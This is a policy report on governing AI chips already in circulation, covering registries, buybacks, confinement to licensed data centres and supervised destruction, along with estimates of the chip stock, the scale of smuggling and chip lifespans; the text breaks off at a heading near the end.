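# Registering, buying back and retiring AI chips that have already been sold

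## Why do AI chips that have already been sold pose a separate problem?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used in modern AI. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, is the best-known example. Companies buy these chips to train AI models and then run them for users. Training means adjusting billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. The term "AI chip" excludes gaming graphics cards, although some buyers have wired those together to train AI.

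Governments that want some control over AI have good reasons to start with chips, which are harder to copy than data and software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that large installations are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips, computing capacity is easy to count, and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain. But governments lose most of their leverage over the supply chain once a chip is sold. A rule imposed on Nvidia can change every chip it sells next year, but not the millions already in data centres, company server rooms and universities.

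Four kinds of policy target the installed base, meaning all the AI chips that have shipped and still work. They are compulsory registration, buyback or trade-in, confinement to licensed or inspected data centres, and supervised destruction at the end of a chip's life.

### Chips, clusters and FLOP

A single H100 is far too slow to train a large model. Manufacturers typically put eight in a server, joined by very fast links, and a fast network connects many servers into a cluster. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of computing power that works as a single system. Most clusters are in one place because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results during training, and distance slows the exchange. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that frontier developers typically train on a large number of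 advanced chips, for example more than 100,000 H100s.

The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, and a real training run might get 40% of that. The duration of a run is then:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

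A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. A run of that size would take about 29 days on 100,000 H100s and around 124 years on 64.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit is convenient but crude because it leaves out memory and networking. The total also doesn't show whether the chips are in one data center or spread across many small sites.

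### What a rule for new chips leaves out

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) that reports or limits where or how someone uses the chip. Phones already have such features. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes, for example, that the iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorised applications.

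The same paper describes three designs for AI chips. In location verification, a chip exchanges short signals with servers at known places, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. With offline licensing, a chip uses up a licence as it computes, and slows or stops when the licence runs out. A bandwidth limit lets only a certain number of chips communicate at full speed, so that nobody can build a training cluster from them.

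A chip is governed if it is subject to a working mechanism of this kind or to continuous outside monitoring, and ungoverned otherwise. If a law required mechanisms in all new chips from tomorrow, every chip sold before then would stay ungoverned, and two obstacles would make that hard to fix remotely.

Chips that have already been sold may lack some of the necessary circuits. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes the most ambitious design, which seals the accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate secure processor that inspects everything going in or out. If someone opens the enclosure, the mechanism destroys the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. A software update can't add an enclosure or a second processor to an H100. O’Gara and colleagues think that firmware or driver updates alone might be enough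 for some weaker mechanisms, since existing chips can already do things like checking that only approved software loads. CNAS agrees that much of the groundwork exists, but warns that such commercial features generally aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, which an owner who wants to cheat would have.

The other obstacle is that owners can decline updates. Petrie and colleagues address this for future chips by having the secure processor block the accelerator unless the owner installs an update regularly, say every three months. A chip without that timer keeps running on its old firmware. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a Forecasting AI Futures blog analysis of the options for older chips, describes a compulsory firmware update as "straightforward". This seems to understate the difficulty, because a government that orders owners to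 install an update has to know who they are and check that they did it. Manufacturers could press owners by withholding support from chips with old firmware, but that would mostly bring in owners who were going to cooperate anyway.

The remaining technical options are physical. Technicians could fit secure components to old servers, though Forecasting AI Futures expects these to be less secure than a mechanism designed into the chip. Governments could also have the hardware at the largest data centres replaced, or scrap everything. The analysis also estimates that developing fully tamper-proof mechanisms will take three to seven years from early 2026, if the work is funded and chipmakers cooperate. Chips sold without mechanisms in the meantime add to the stock that someone has to deal with later.

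### The four policies, as a university would meet them

Suppose a university owns 64 H100s in eight servers, which its chemists, linguists and medical researchers share. It bought them lawfully with research grants before any of the four policies existed.

Registration would require the university to tell an official chip registry which chips it has and where they are. This is called retroactive registration because the duty begins after the purchase. The university would have to find 64 serial numbers, name somebody responsible, and report whenever a chip moved, broke or changed hands. A registry restricts nothing by itself, so the university could keep using the chips as before, but the other policies rely on the registry. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), location checks are more useful when regulators can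 compare them with a central registry.

In a buyback, the government or a manufacturer pays the university to surrender its chips. In a trade-in, the university instead gets credit towards governed chips and must accept any reporting or licensing requirements that come with them. If either scheme is voluntary, the university will compare the offer with the chips' second-hand price and consider the disruption to its research. A university that expects to replace its servers next year anyway has good reason to take the money, but the programme would then be paying for a replacement that would have happened without it.

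Confinement, which would let existing chips run only in licensed or inspected data centres, would change the university's daily work most. The university would have to get its basement through an inspection or move its eight servers to a facility that has passed one, and researchers would log in remotely. This would be a nuisance for the linguists, but it could end a project for the medical researchers if they have promised a hospital that patient records will never leave the campus.

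Supervised retirement costs the university nothing until its chips are old. It could then no longer sell them to a dealer or discard them as electronic waste. A supervisor would check each serial number against the registry, watch the chips being made permanently unusable, and issue a destruction certificate. The university would lose the resale value, which for H100s can be a good part of the price of a replacement.

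### Three purposes that need different coverage

Proposals for AI chips that have already been sold tend to serve one of three purposes: catching export violations, overseeing large domestic developers, or verifying an international limit on AI training. A scheme that is good enough for catching smugglers can be useless for verifying a treaty. Whether a policy should cover small owners, such as a university with 64 chips, also depends on its purpose.

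The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but CNAS wrote in 2024 that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held a chip after export. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because researchers have to infer the undetected cases from the detected ones. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom Tavenner interviewed, says enforcement should aim to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, since stopping every case is impossible. By that standard, even a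 partial registry would help. One that covered only half the chips in Malaysia would have had an even chance of including those 2,400, and if it had, their absence at the next check would have given investigators a lead. Most of the chips that matter are abroad, and those owned by an American university matter mainly when it sells old servers to a dealer who exports them.

Domestic oversight means knowing who is training the most capable models, and on what scale. It can be limited to large-scale computing, but it has to cover nearly all of it. O'Gara and colleagues count only a handful of frontier developers and would exempt start-ups and academic researchers, and Sastry and colleagues likewise advise governments to exclude small-scale computing. Missing one data centre with 100,000 chips would defeat the purpose, even though a regulator could safely overlook a thousand basements of chips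 like the university's. Since developers also rent chips, the duty has to fall on data centre operators as well as developers.

The most demanding case is an international agreement to cap the total FLOP of any training run. Petrie and colleagues observe that such agreements are hard because states lack a trusted third party to verify compliance, and each will worry about what the others have kept back. For every million H100-equivalents in a country, a 10% gap in the declarations leaves 100,000 unaccounted for, enough for a frontier-scale cluster. Small owners matter in this case because about 1,600 universities with 64 H100s each would together hold that many. This is why the most far-reaching proposals, such as the draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would bring existing chips into monitored facilities.

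Chips in 1,600 basements aren't a cluster, though, and a government that collected them or linked them with fast cables would risk being noticed. An agreement might therefore tolerate small holdings that stay where they are. The main difficulty is deciding how small they must be, because the right limit changes over time. CNAS notes that better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the amount of hardware needed for any given dangerous capability, so a threshold that safely exempts the university today may be too generous in five years.

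### What governments have adopted so far

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted any of the four policies for AI chips. The closest measure is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued it to stop foreign companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026).

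The rule requires a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation if the operator later starts selling that much capacity to such customers. Data centres that were doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions", according to wording quoted in Morrison Foerster's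 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Like confinement, this makes the lawful use of a chip sold years ago depend on a government's permission. But the requirement depends on who the customer is, so a data centre without such customers needs neither a licence nor an inspection. The legal basis is also open to challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations.

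The rule also includes a limited form of registration. Exporters who supply American-headquartered users in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without a licence must file monthly reports giving the product, quantity and destination of each transaction. These reports cover only new transactions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also abolished the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, which approved individual foreign data centres in advance. That scheme was the closest thing to a list of licensed sites.

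The university's 64 H100s are about a twelfth of the threshold. Nothing would change for it in Ohio, but if it were in São Paulo, selling the chips to another Brazilian institution would now generally require an American licence, though it could keep using them.

Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed. The committee text of March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*,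 but this is a company condition rather than a government rule.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, told reporters that he will propose a stricter law in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). It would require every advanced processor to check its licence before connecting. To run this check, chips already sold would probably need a firmware update, which their owners would have to install.

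## How many AI chips exist, and how many can be traced to an owner?

No government keeps a list of the world's AI chips, so researchers have to estimate the total from company accounts, analysts' reports and customs records. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, has made the most thorough public attempt. It estimates that the world's AI chips amounted to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that total.

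### Chips or H100-equivalents?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives Epoch's total as 20.2 million "chips". It reports that Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them and attributed 1.12 million to China, which leaves 3.36 million with other owners.

These numbers are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25% of the world total, so the total must be about 20 million. The 15.7 million is also consistent with this unit, since it equals the five companies' 14.3 million (71% of the total) plus Epoch's estimates for the cloud provider CoreWeave (about 850,000) and Elon Musk's xAI (about 550,000).

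A registry would list physical chips rather than H100-equivalents. Epoch converts between the two using rated peak speed, so it counts one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100) as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an older A100 as about a third of one. The number of physical chips is harder to determine. Nvidia has said that it shipped 7 million H100-generation and Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025, and Google received roughly 2 million of its own chips in each of 2024 and 2025. Together that is about 11 million chips, before adding those from Amazon, AMD and Huawei or Nvidia's sales to China.

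Epoch AI's ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025 to 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which means about 13.5 million were added that year. It also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that pace held, 2026 would add about 34 million and bring the total to about 54 million by the end of December. If additions only doubled, the total would be about 47 million. Both figures are extrapolations, but recent shipments also suggest rapid growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity was 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the previous quarter's figure.

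### From the factory to the first sale

Manufacturers make an AI accelerator by joining one or more processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a single base, a process called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates this packaging and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. An analyst who knows TSMC's packaging capacity, how many chips fit on a wafer and what share of them work can calculate the maximum number of chips TSMC could have packaged. A similar calculation for memory gives another maximum, and the lower of the two is the limit on production.

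Epoch AI checks its estimates of chip sales against production data. Its *Methodology* for chip components describes how it estimates the supply of processor wafers from TSMC's revenue, packaging from reported capacity, and memory from suppliers' disclosures. It then calculates what share of each supply the estimated chip sales would have used. A share above 100% would mean that an estimate was wrong. The check can miss a modest overcount or undercount, since factories may have had spare capacity or a stockpile of parts.

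The sales estimates themselves mostly come from dividing revenue by price. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales sets out how Epoch splits this revenue among chip models, using comments that Nvidia's executives make to investors, and divides each part by an average price:

chips shipped = revenue from that model ÷ average price per chip

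The main weakness in estimating the number of chips from revenue is that their price is uncertain. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and its upgrade, the H200, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Press reports and analysts' estimates are compatible with both prices. Some quote the price of a bare chip and others a share of the price of a whole server, and large customers get unpublished discounts.

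Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided a rare check on Epoch's estimates. He said that through October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 6 million Blackwells, excluding China. He turned out to be counting the two dies in each Blackwell separately, so the number of Blackwell chips was 3 million. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million of the older chips and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, a shortfall of 460,000 chips or more than a million H100-equivalents, although the overcount of older chips offsets some of this. Epoch has more confidence in its estimates for Nvidia than in those for any other company.

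Epoch estimates the number of Google chips from Broadcom's revenue and the price per chip, which it estimates from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says an update to this model raised the estimated number of chips by 5.28%. The estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90% intervals across all chipmakers have an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

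Epoch AI has no data on smaller manufacturers such as Groq, Cerebras and Intel, and it leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch reasonably argues that these omissions hardly change the world total. They matter more for a registry, since Meta alone has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips.

### From the first sale to the data centre

Nvidia has to estimate where some of its chips end up. It often sells to a server maker such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro, and books the revenue when it delivers the chips to that company. The server maker or a distributor then sells the finished machines to somebody else. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from customers headquartered in Taiwan. Using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from those customers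 was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

Server makers' and distributors' invoices would fill much of this gap, but they are mostly private and list only the next buyer. Customs records are a partial substitute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs categories for servers also include machines without AI chips.

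Some buyers publish figures on their holdings. CoreWeave told investors that it had 250,000 AI chips and 360 megawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2024, but gave only the megawatts for 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership calculates the power per chip from the 2024 figures, adjusts for the higher consumption of Blackwell chips, and estimates that CoreWeave held about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch calculated that the chips in use should have earned about $4.9 billion that year at plausible rental prices, and CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

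Most large buyers disclose less. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of the year, but it never confirmed that it reached that number. The others publish their total capital spending, which includes buildings, power equipment and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

### What "traced to an owner" means

Epoch estimates who owns AI chips by dividing an estimated total among companies according to their estimated shares of Nvidia's sales, then adding the custom chips that Google and Amazon use themselves. Nobody has matched the 15.7 million H100-equivalents of chips to their owners one by one. Epoch estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7–8%. It started with analysts' estimates and adjusted them to fit Nvidia's statements about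 its largest customers. It raised Meta's share from 11% because a constant share looked implausible given the company's growing capital spending.

There is also a correction for discounts. If large companies account for a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, their share of revenue understates their share of chips by this factor:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, they get 3–6% more chips than their spending alone would suggest.

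Epoch's estimates are a sensible way to find out which companies control most of the world's computing power. But an inspector couldn't use them to check whether Microsoft has declared all of its chips, because an inspector who found 5% fewer than Epoch expected would have good reason to doubt the estimate before doubting Microsoft's declaration.

The 3.36 million H100-equivalents with other owners are held by groups such as smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses with their own servers and scientific laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Tesla alone has reported 120,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of this, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". That seems plausible, though it is based on judgement rather than calculation.

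Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch, looking only for large sites, has identified facilities that hold 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. It separately estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. In the ownership data, Chinese companies hold just over 5%, a figure that excludes smuggled chips and foreign companies' chips in China.

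### Where the trail breaks

A single data centre can involve several companies. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or part-own the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power. Epoch attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI chips, barely appear in the ownership data. Colossus 2, an xAI data centre in Tennessee, belongs partly to outside investors. Epoch assigns it to xAI for simplicity, but a law would have to specify which of the owners must register the chips.

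Resale is harder to follow because the manufacturer's accounts end with the first sale. If the university with 64 H100s sold its eight servers to a dealer, the chips would still be counted in Nvidia's shipments and probably in Epoch's "other" category, wherever they went next. Older chips are even harder to trace. CoreWeave reported 17,000 chips at the end of 2022, but Epoch leaves them out because it doesn't know which models they were and thinks many are no longer in service. It is unknown whether they were scrapped or went to another company.

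A bankruptcy could scatter many chips at once. Some companies have pledged their clusters as collateral for loans. If one of them failed, the lender or a liquidator could take the servers and auction them in lots, perhaps to buyers in several countries. The failed company might hold the only complete list of serial numbers and have no staff left to provide it.

### How many chips have smugglers moved to China?

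Smuggled chips are the best-studied part of the untraced stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals 466,000 physical chips, close to the figure Tavenner cites. Most of these chips are probably among the 3.36 million Epoch assigns to other owners, because the known smuggling cases went through server makers and small Asian cloud companies.

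Epoch made its estimate in two ways. It started with the supply side, adding up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the 282,000. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China, though the indictment specifically says only that $510 million worth arrived. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has established this, so Epoch's model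 allows for the possibility that none did.

The adjustment for undiscovered smuggling has an even weaker basis. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all chip smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly because those are typical detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. There is no direct evidence that chip smuggling resembles either.

For its demand-side estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the total to allow for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 chips, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The result agrees with the supply-side estimate, but this is only weak evidence for either one, because both ranges are so wide that they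 were almost certain to overlap.

Earlier estimates were smaller. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Using a model, CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled during 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended this estimate to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. The three estimates aren't independent, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch took much of its demand-side model from CNAS.

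The investigative group C4ADS (2026) searched six months of government records for diverted chips and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume". The same is probably true of every count based on discovered cases.

### Shipped, minus retired, minus declared

Suppose every country had introduced a registry at the end of 2025. A regulator could then estimate what was missing with a simple balance:

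unaccounted for = shipped − retired − declared

In the example below, the figures for shipments and large owners' holdings come from Epoch. Those for retirement and smaller owners' declarations are invented.

| | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Shipped | 20.2 |
| Retired, all by smaller owners (assumed) | −0.4 |
| Declared by the seven large American owners | −15.7 |
| Declared by Chinese companies | −1.1 |
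| Declared by all other owners (assumed) | −2.0 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **1.0** |

A 5% error in the shipment total would be 1.0 million H100-equivalents, the same as the number missing. If the true total were 5% lower, none would be missing, and if it were 5% higher, 2 million would be. Even honest declarations from the large owners would not reduce this uncertainty, because the error applies to the whole stock and the regulator is looking for the small remainder left after subtracting declared chips.

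For comparison, the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and was once the largest known in the world, according to Epoch AI. A 5% error in the total could be large enough to miss all of it, or to miss ten clusters of 100,000 chips each, the size that frontier developers typically use. If the stock reaches 54 million at the end of 2026, a 5% error will be 2.7 million.

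An outside estimate is unlikely to be within 5% of the true total. Epoch's 90% interval for Google-designed chips alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

### What nuclear inspectors do about missing material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, uses a similar balance. For each part of a plant and each accounting period, inspectors calculate:

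material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments out − closing stock

The answer is rarely zero at a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, because some of the plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. Inspectors therefore calculate the standard deviation of the result, σ, which is the typical size of the combined errors. They treat a shortfall as suspicious only if it is too large to be a likely accident. If they accept a false alarm 5% of the time, the threshold is about 1.65σ. The amount diverted has to be about 3.3σ for the measured shortfall to have a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold.

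If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error, the standard deviation of its annual balance is 80 kg, and the balance would reliably reveal only a loss of about 264 kg or more. The IAEA considers 8 kg enough that somebody could make a bomb. Inspectors therefore also draw up balances more than once a year and use seals and cameras.

By the same arithmetic, if σ is 5% of the stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the alarm threshold is about 1.7 million, and a regulator could count on noticing a diversion only if it reached 3.3 million. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. To detect it reliably, the regulator would need a σ of about 30,000, or 0.15% of the stock. More quarters of data might not help much, because a wrong assumption about prices pushes every quarter's estimate in the same direction.

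But chips are discrete objects with serial numbers, so they are better compared to the fuel assemblies at a nuclear reactor, which inspectors count one by one. A single missing assembly requires an explanation. Manufacturers know how many chips they have shipped, so a registry that started with their serial numbers would not need to estimate the total by dividing revenue by price. This would remove most of the error in the first line of the balance.

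Counting AI chips and tracing their owners depends on having access to the manufacturers' records and being able to trust them. The United States could order Nvidia to hand over its records, but it would have to trust Huawei's or negotiate an audit. Outside estimates are particularly weak for Huawei. Epoch estimates the company's output from analysts and press reports, and assumes that it sold everything it made.

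Delivery delays would complicate the count even if every list were perfect. Chips spend weeks with server makers, on ships and in storage before anyone switches them on. At the average rate of 2025, a five-week delay would leave about 1.3 million H100-equivalents between the manufacturer and the data centre on any given day. A registry would wrongly show these chips as missing unless server makers and distributors declared their stock on the same date as everyone else.

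## How fast would the ungoverned stock shrink without any policy?

If every AI chip sold from tomorrow were governed, the older chips would probably lose little of their total capacity for about three years, and most of it over the next four. Their share of the world's computing power would fall much sooner, because new chips would add so much more. Any policy for existing chips has to improve on this baseline.

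Chips leave the stock when they break, or when nobody finds them worth running. Companies also write down the value of their chips over a fixed number of years, but reaching a book value of zero doesn't affect how well a chip works.

### How often do chips break?

Little public data exists on how many AI chips fail permanently. Meta published the best-known figures in 2024, from training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed about half to faults in the chips or their memory. That is a yearly rate of roughly 8 faults per 100 chips. The rate of permanent failure should be lower, since technicians can often reset or repair a faulty chip. However, 54 days is too short to show whether chips fail more often as they age. Even if 8% of chips failed permanently every year, about half would still work after eight years.

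Other claims about failure are weaker. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* mentions an unnamed Google architect who estimated in 2024 that data-centre chips last one to three years. It also cites Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, who says that A100s sold six years ago still run at full utilisation. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making that claim, and the A100s still running don't show how many have failed.

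### When is an old chip not worth running?

An owner has a reason to switch off a working chip when its income no longer covers power, cooling and space. Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts per chip, and the H100 version draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If power, cooling and space together cost 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, an A100 costs about 24 cents an hour to keep running, and an H100 about 38 cents.

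H100s earn far more than they cost to run. In March 2026, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract was $2.35 an hour, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Rent would have to fall by more than 80% before it no longer covered the running costs. At the March 2026 rent, the university's 64 H100s could earn about $1.3 million a year, against running costs of about $210,000.

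*AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that when a data centre can't get more electricity, an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to earn several times as much. An owner might therefore remove H100s that still make money. But many older buildings can't take the newest machines. Tom's Hardware notes that they typically supply about 20 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's current racks draw 120 to 140 and need liquid cooling. Until owners rebuild these halls, they can only keep using old chips or leave the space empty.

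Removing a chip from one data centre doesn't take it out of the installed base, either. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* describes how first owners usually sell their chips on the second-hand market.

### The dispute over useful lives

Large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in most cases. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, compiled the figures from their latest annual reports:

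| Company | Stated life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, some five | Cut some from six to five in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in January 2023 |

None of these reports lists AI chips separately from other servers. The useful life a company chooses also has a large effect on its profit. Depreciation on $1 billion of servers costs $200 million a year over five years but $167 million over six. Amazon explained in its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* that it had shortened some useful lives because technology was developing faster. Meta lengthened its own from the same month and expected this to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The two companies buy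 similar equipment but changed their estimates in opposite directions, so these numbers are poor evidence of how long a chip lasts.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the cloud companies of exaggerating the useful lives of their hardware. *Tech Investor Michael Burry Alleges Accounting Irregularities at Hyperscalers* reports his estimate that, given product cycles of two to three years, they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia responded with a memo to Wall Street analysts, and Burry stood by his analysis, according to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025).

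Sceptics had two good arguments. DSHR's Blog's *Depreciation* (2025) compared AI chips with Bitcoin mining machines, which had an estimated economic life of 16 months even though their owners depreciated them over five years. The comparison is imperfect because Bitcoin miners compete for a fixed number of new coins, so better machines reduce what the old ones earn, whereas demand for AI computing can grow along with supply. CITP Blog argued that the second-hand market probably could not absorb so many old chips, since Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year and most businesses rent computing power instead of running their own.

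So far, rental prices have contradicted the sceptics. SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that some customers were renewing at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian article using figures from the data company Silicon Data, reports that H100 rents rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch.

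The size of the increase is uncertain. In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published rental data from Ornn, a company that tracks computing prices. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* says that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100, citing the same firm. According to the Russian account, H100 rents first fell to about 23% below their January level while SemiAnalysis' contract prices were rising. a16z has invested in Ornn, as a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* states.

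Short-term rents vary even more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) found on-demand offers from about $2 to $12 an hour and one widely cited median of $3.39.

Resale prices are harder to establish. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found H100 cards listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. Laurent's *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) reports asking prices for the smaller version of the A100 of $10,000 to $12,000 new and about $7,800 refurbished, and quotes a Reddit user who put used cards at $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent warns that such figures don't establish a market-wide price. Still, they suggest that a buyback would have to pay thousands of dollars even for a six-year-old chip.

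TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* reports Silicon Data's finding that A100s and H100s are worth well above what three- or five-year depreciation would imply. An A100 bought in 2020 would have depreciated to zero by now on either schedule, so any resale value would exceed the implied one.

These prices reflect a temporary shortage. SemiAnalysis attributes part of the rise to expensive memory, which made new servers so costly that some operators delayed or abandoned purchases. If supply catches up with demand, CITP Blog's argument could still prove right. But policy planners can't count on chips disappearing after three years when six-year-old ones still have customers.

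### A cohort model

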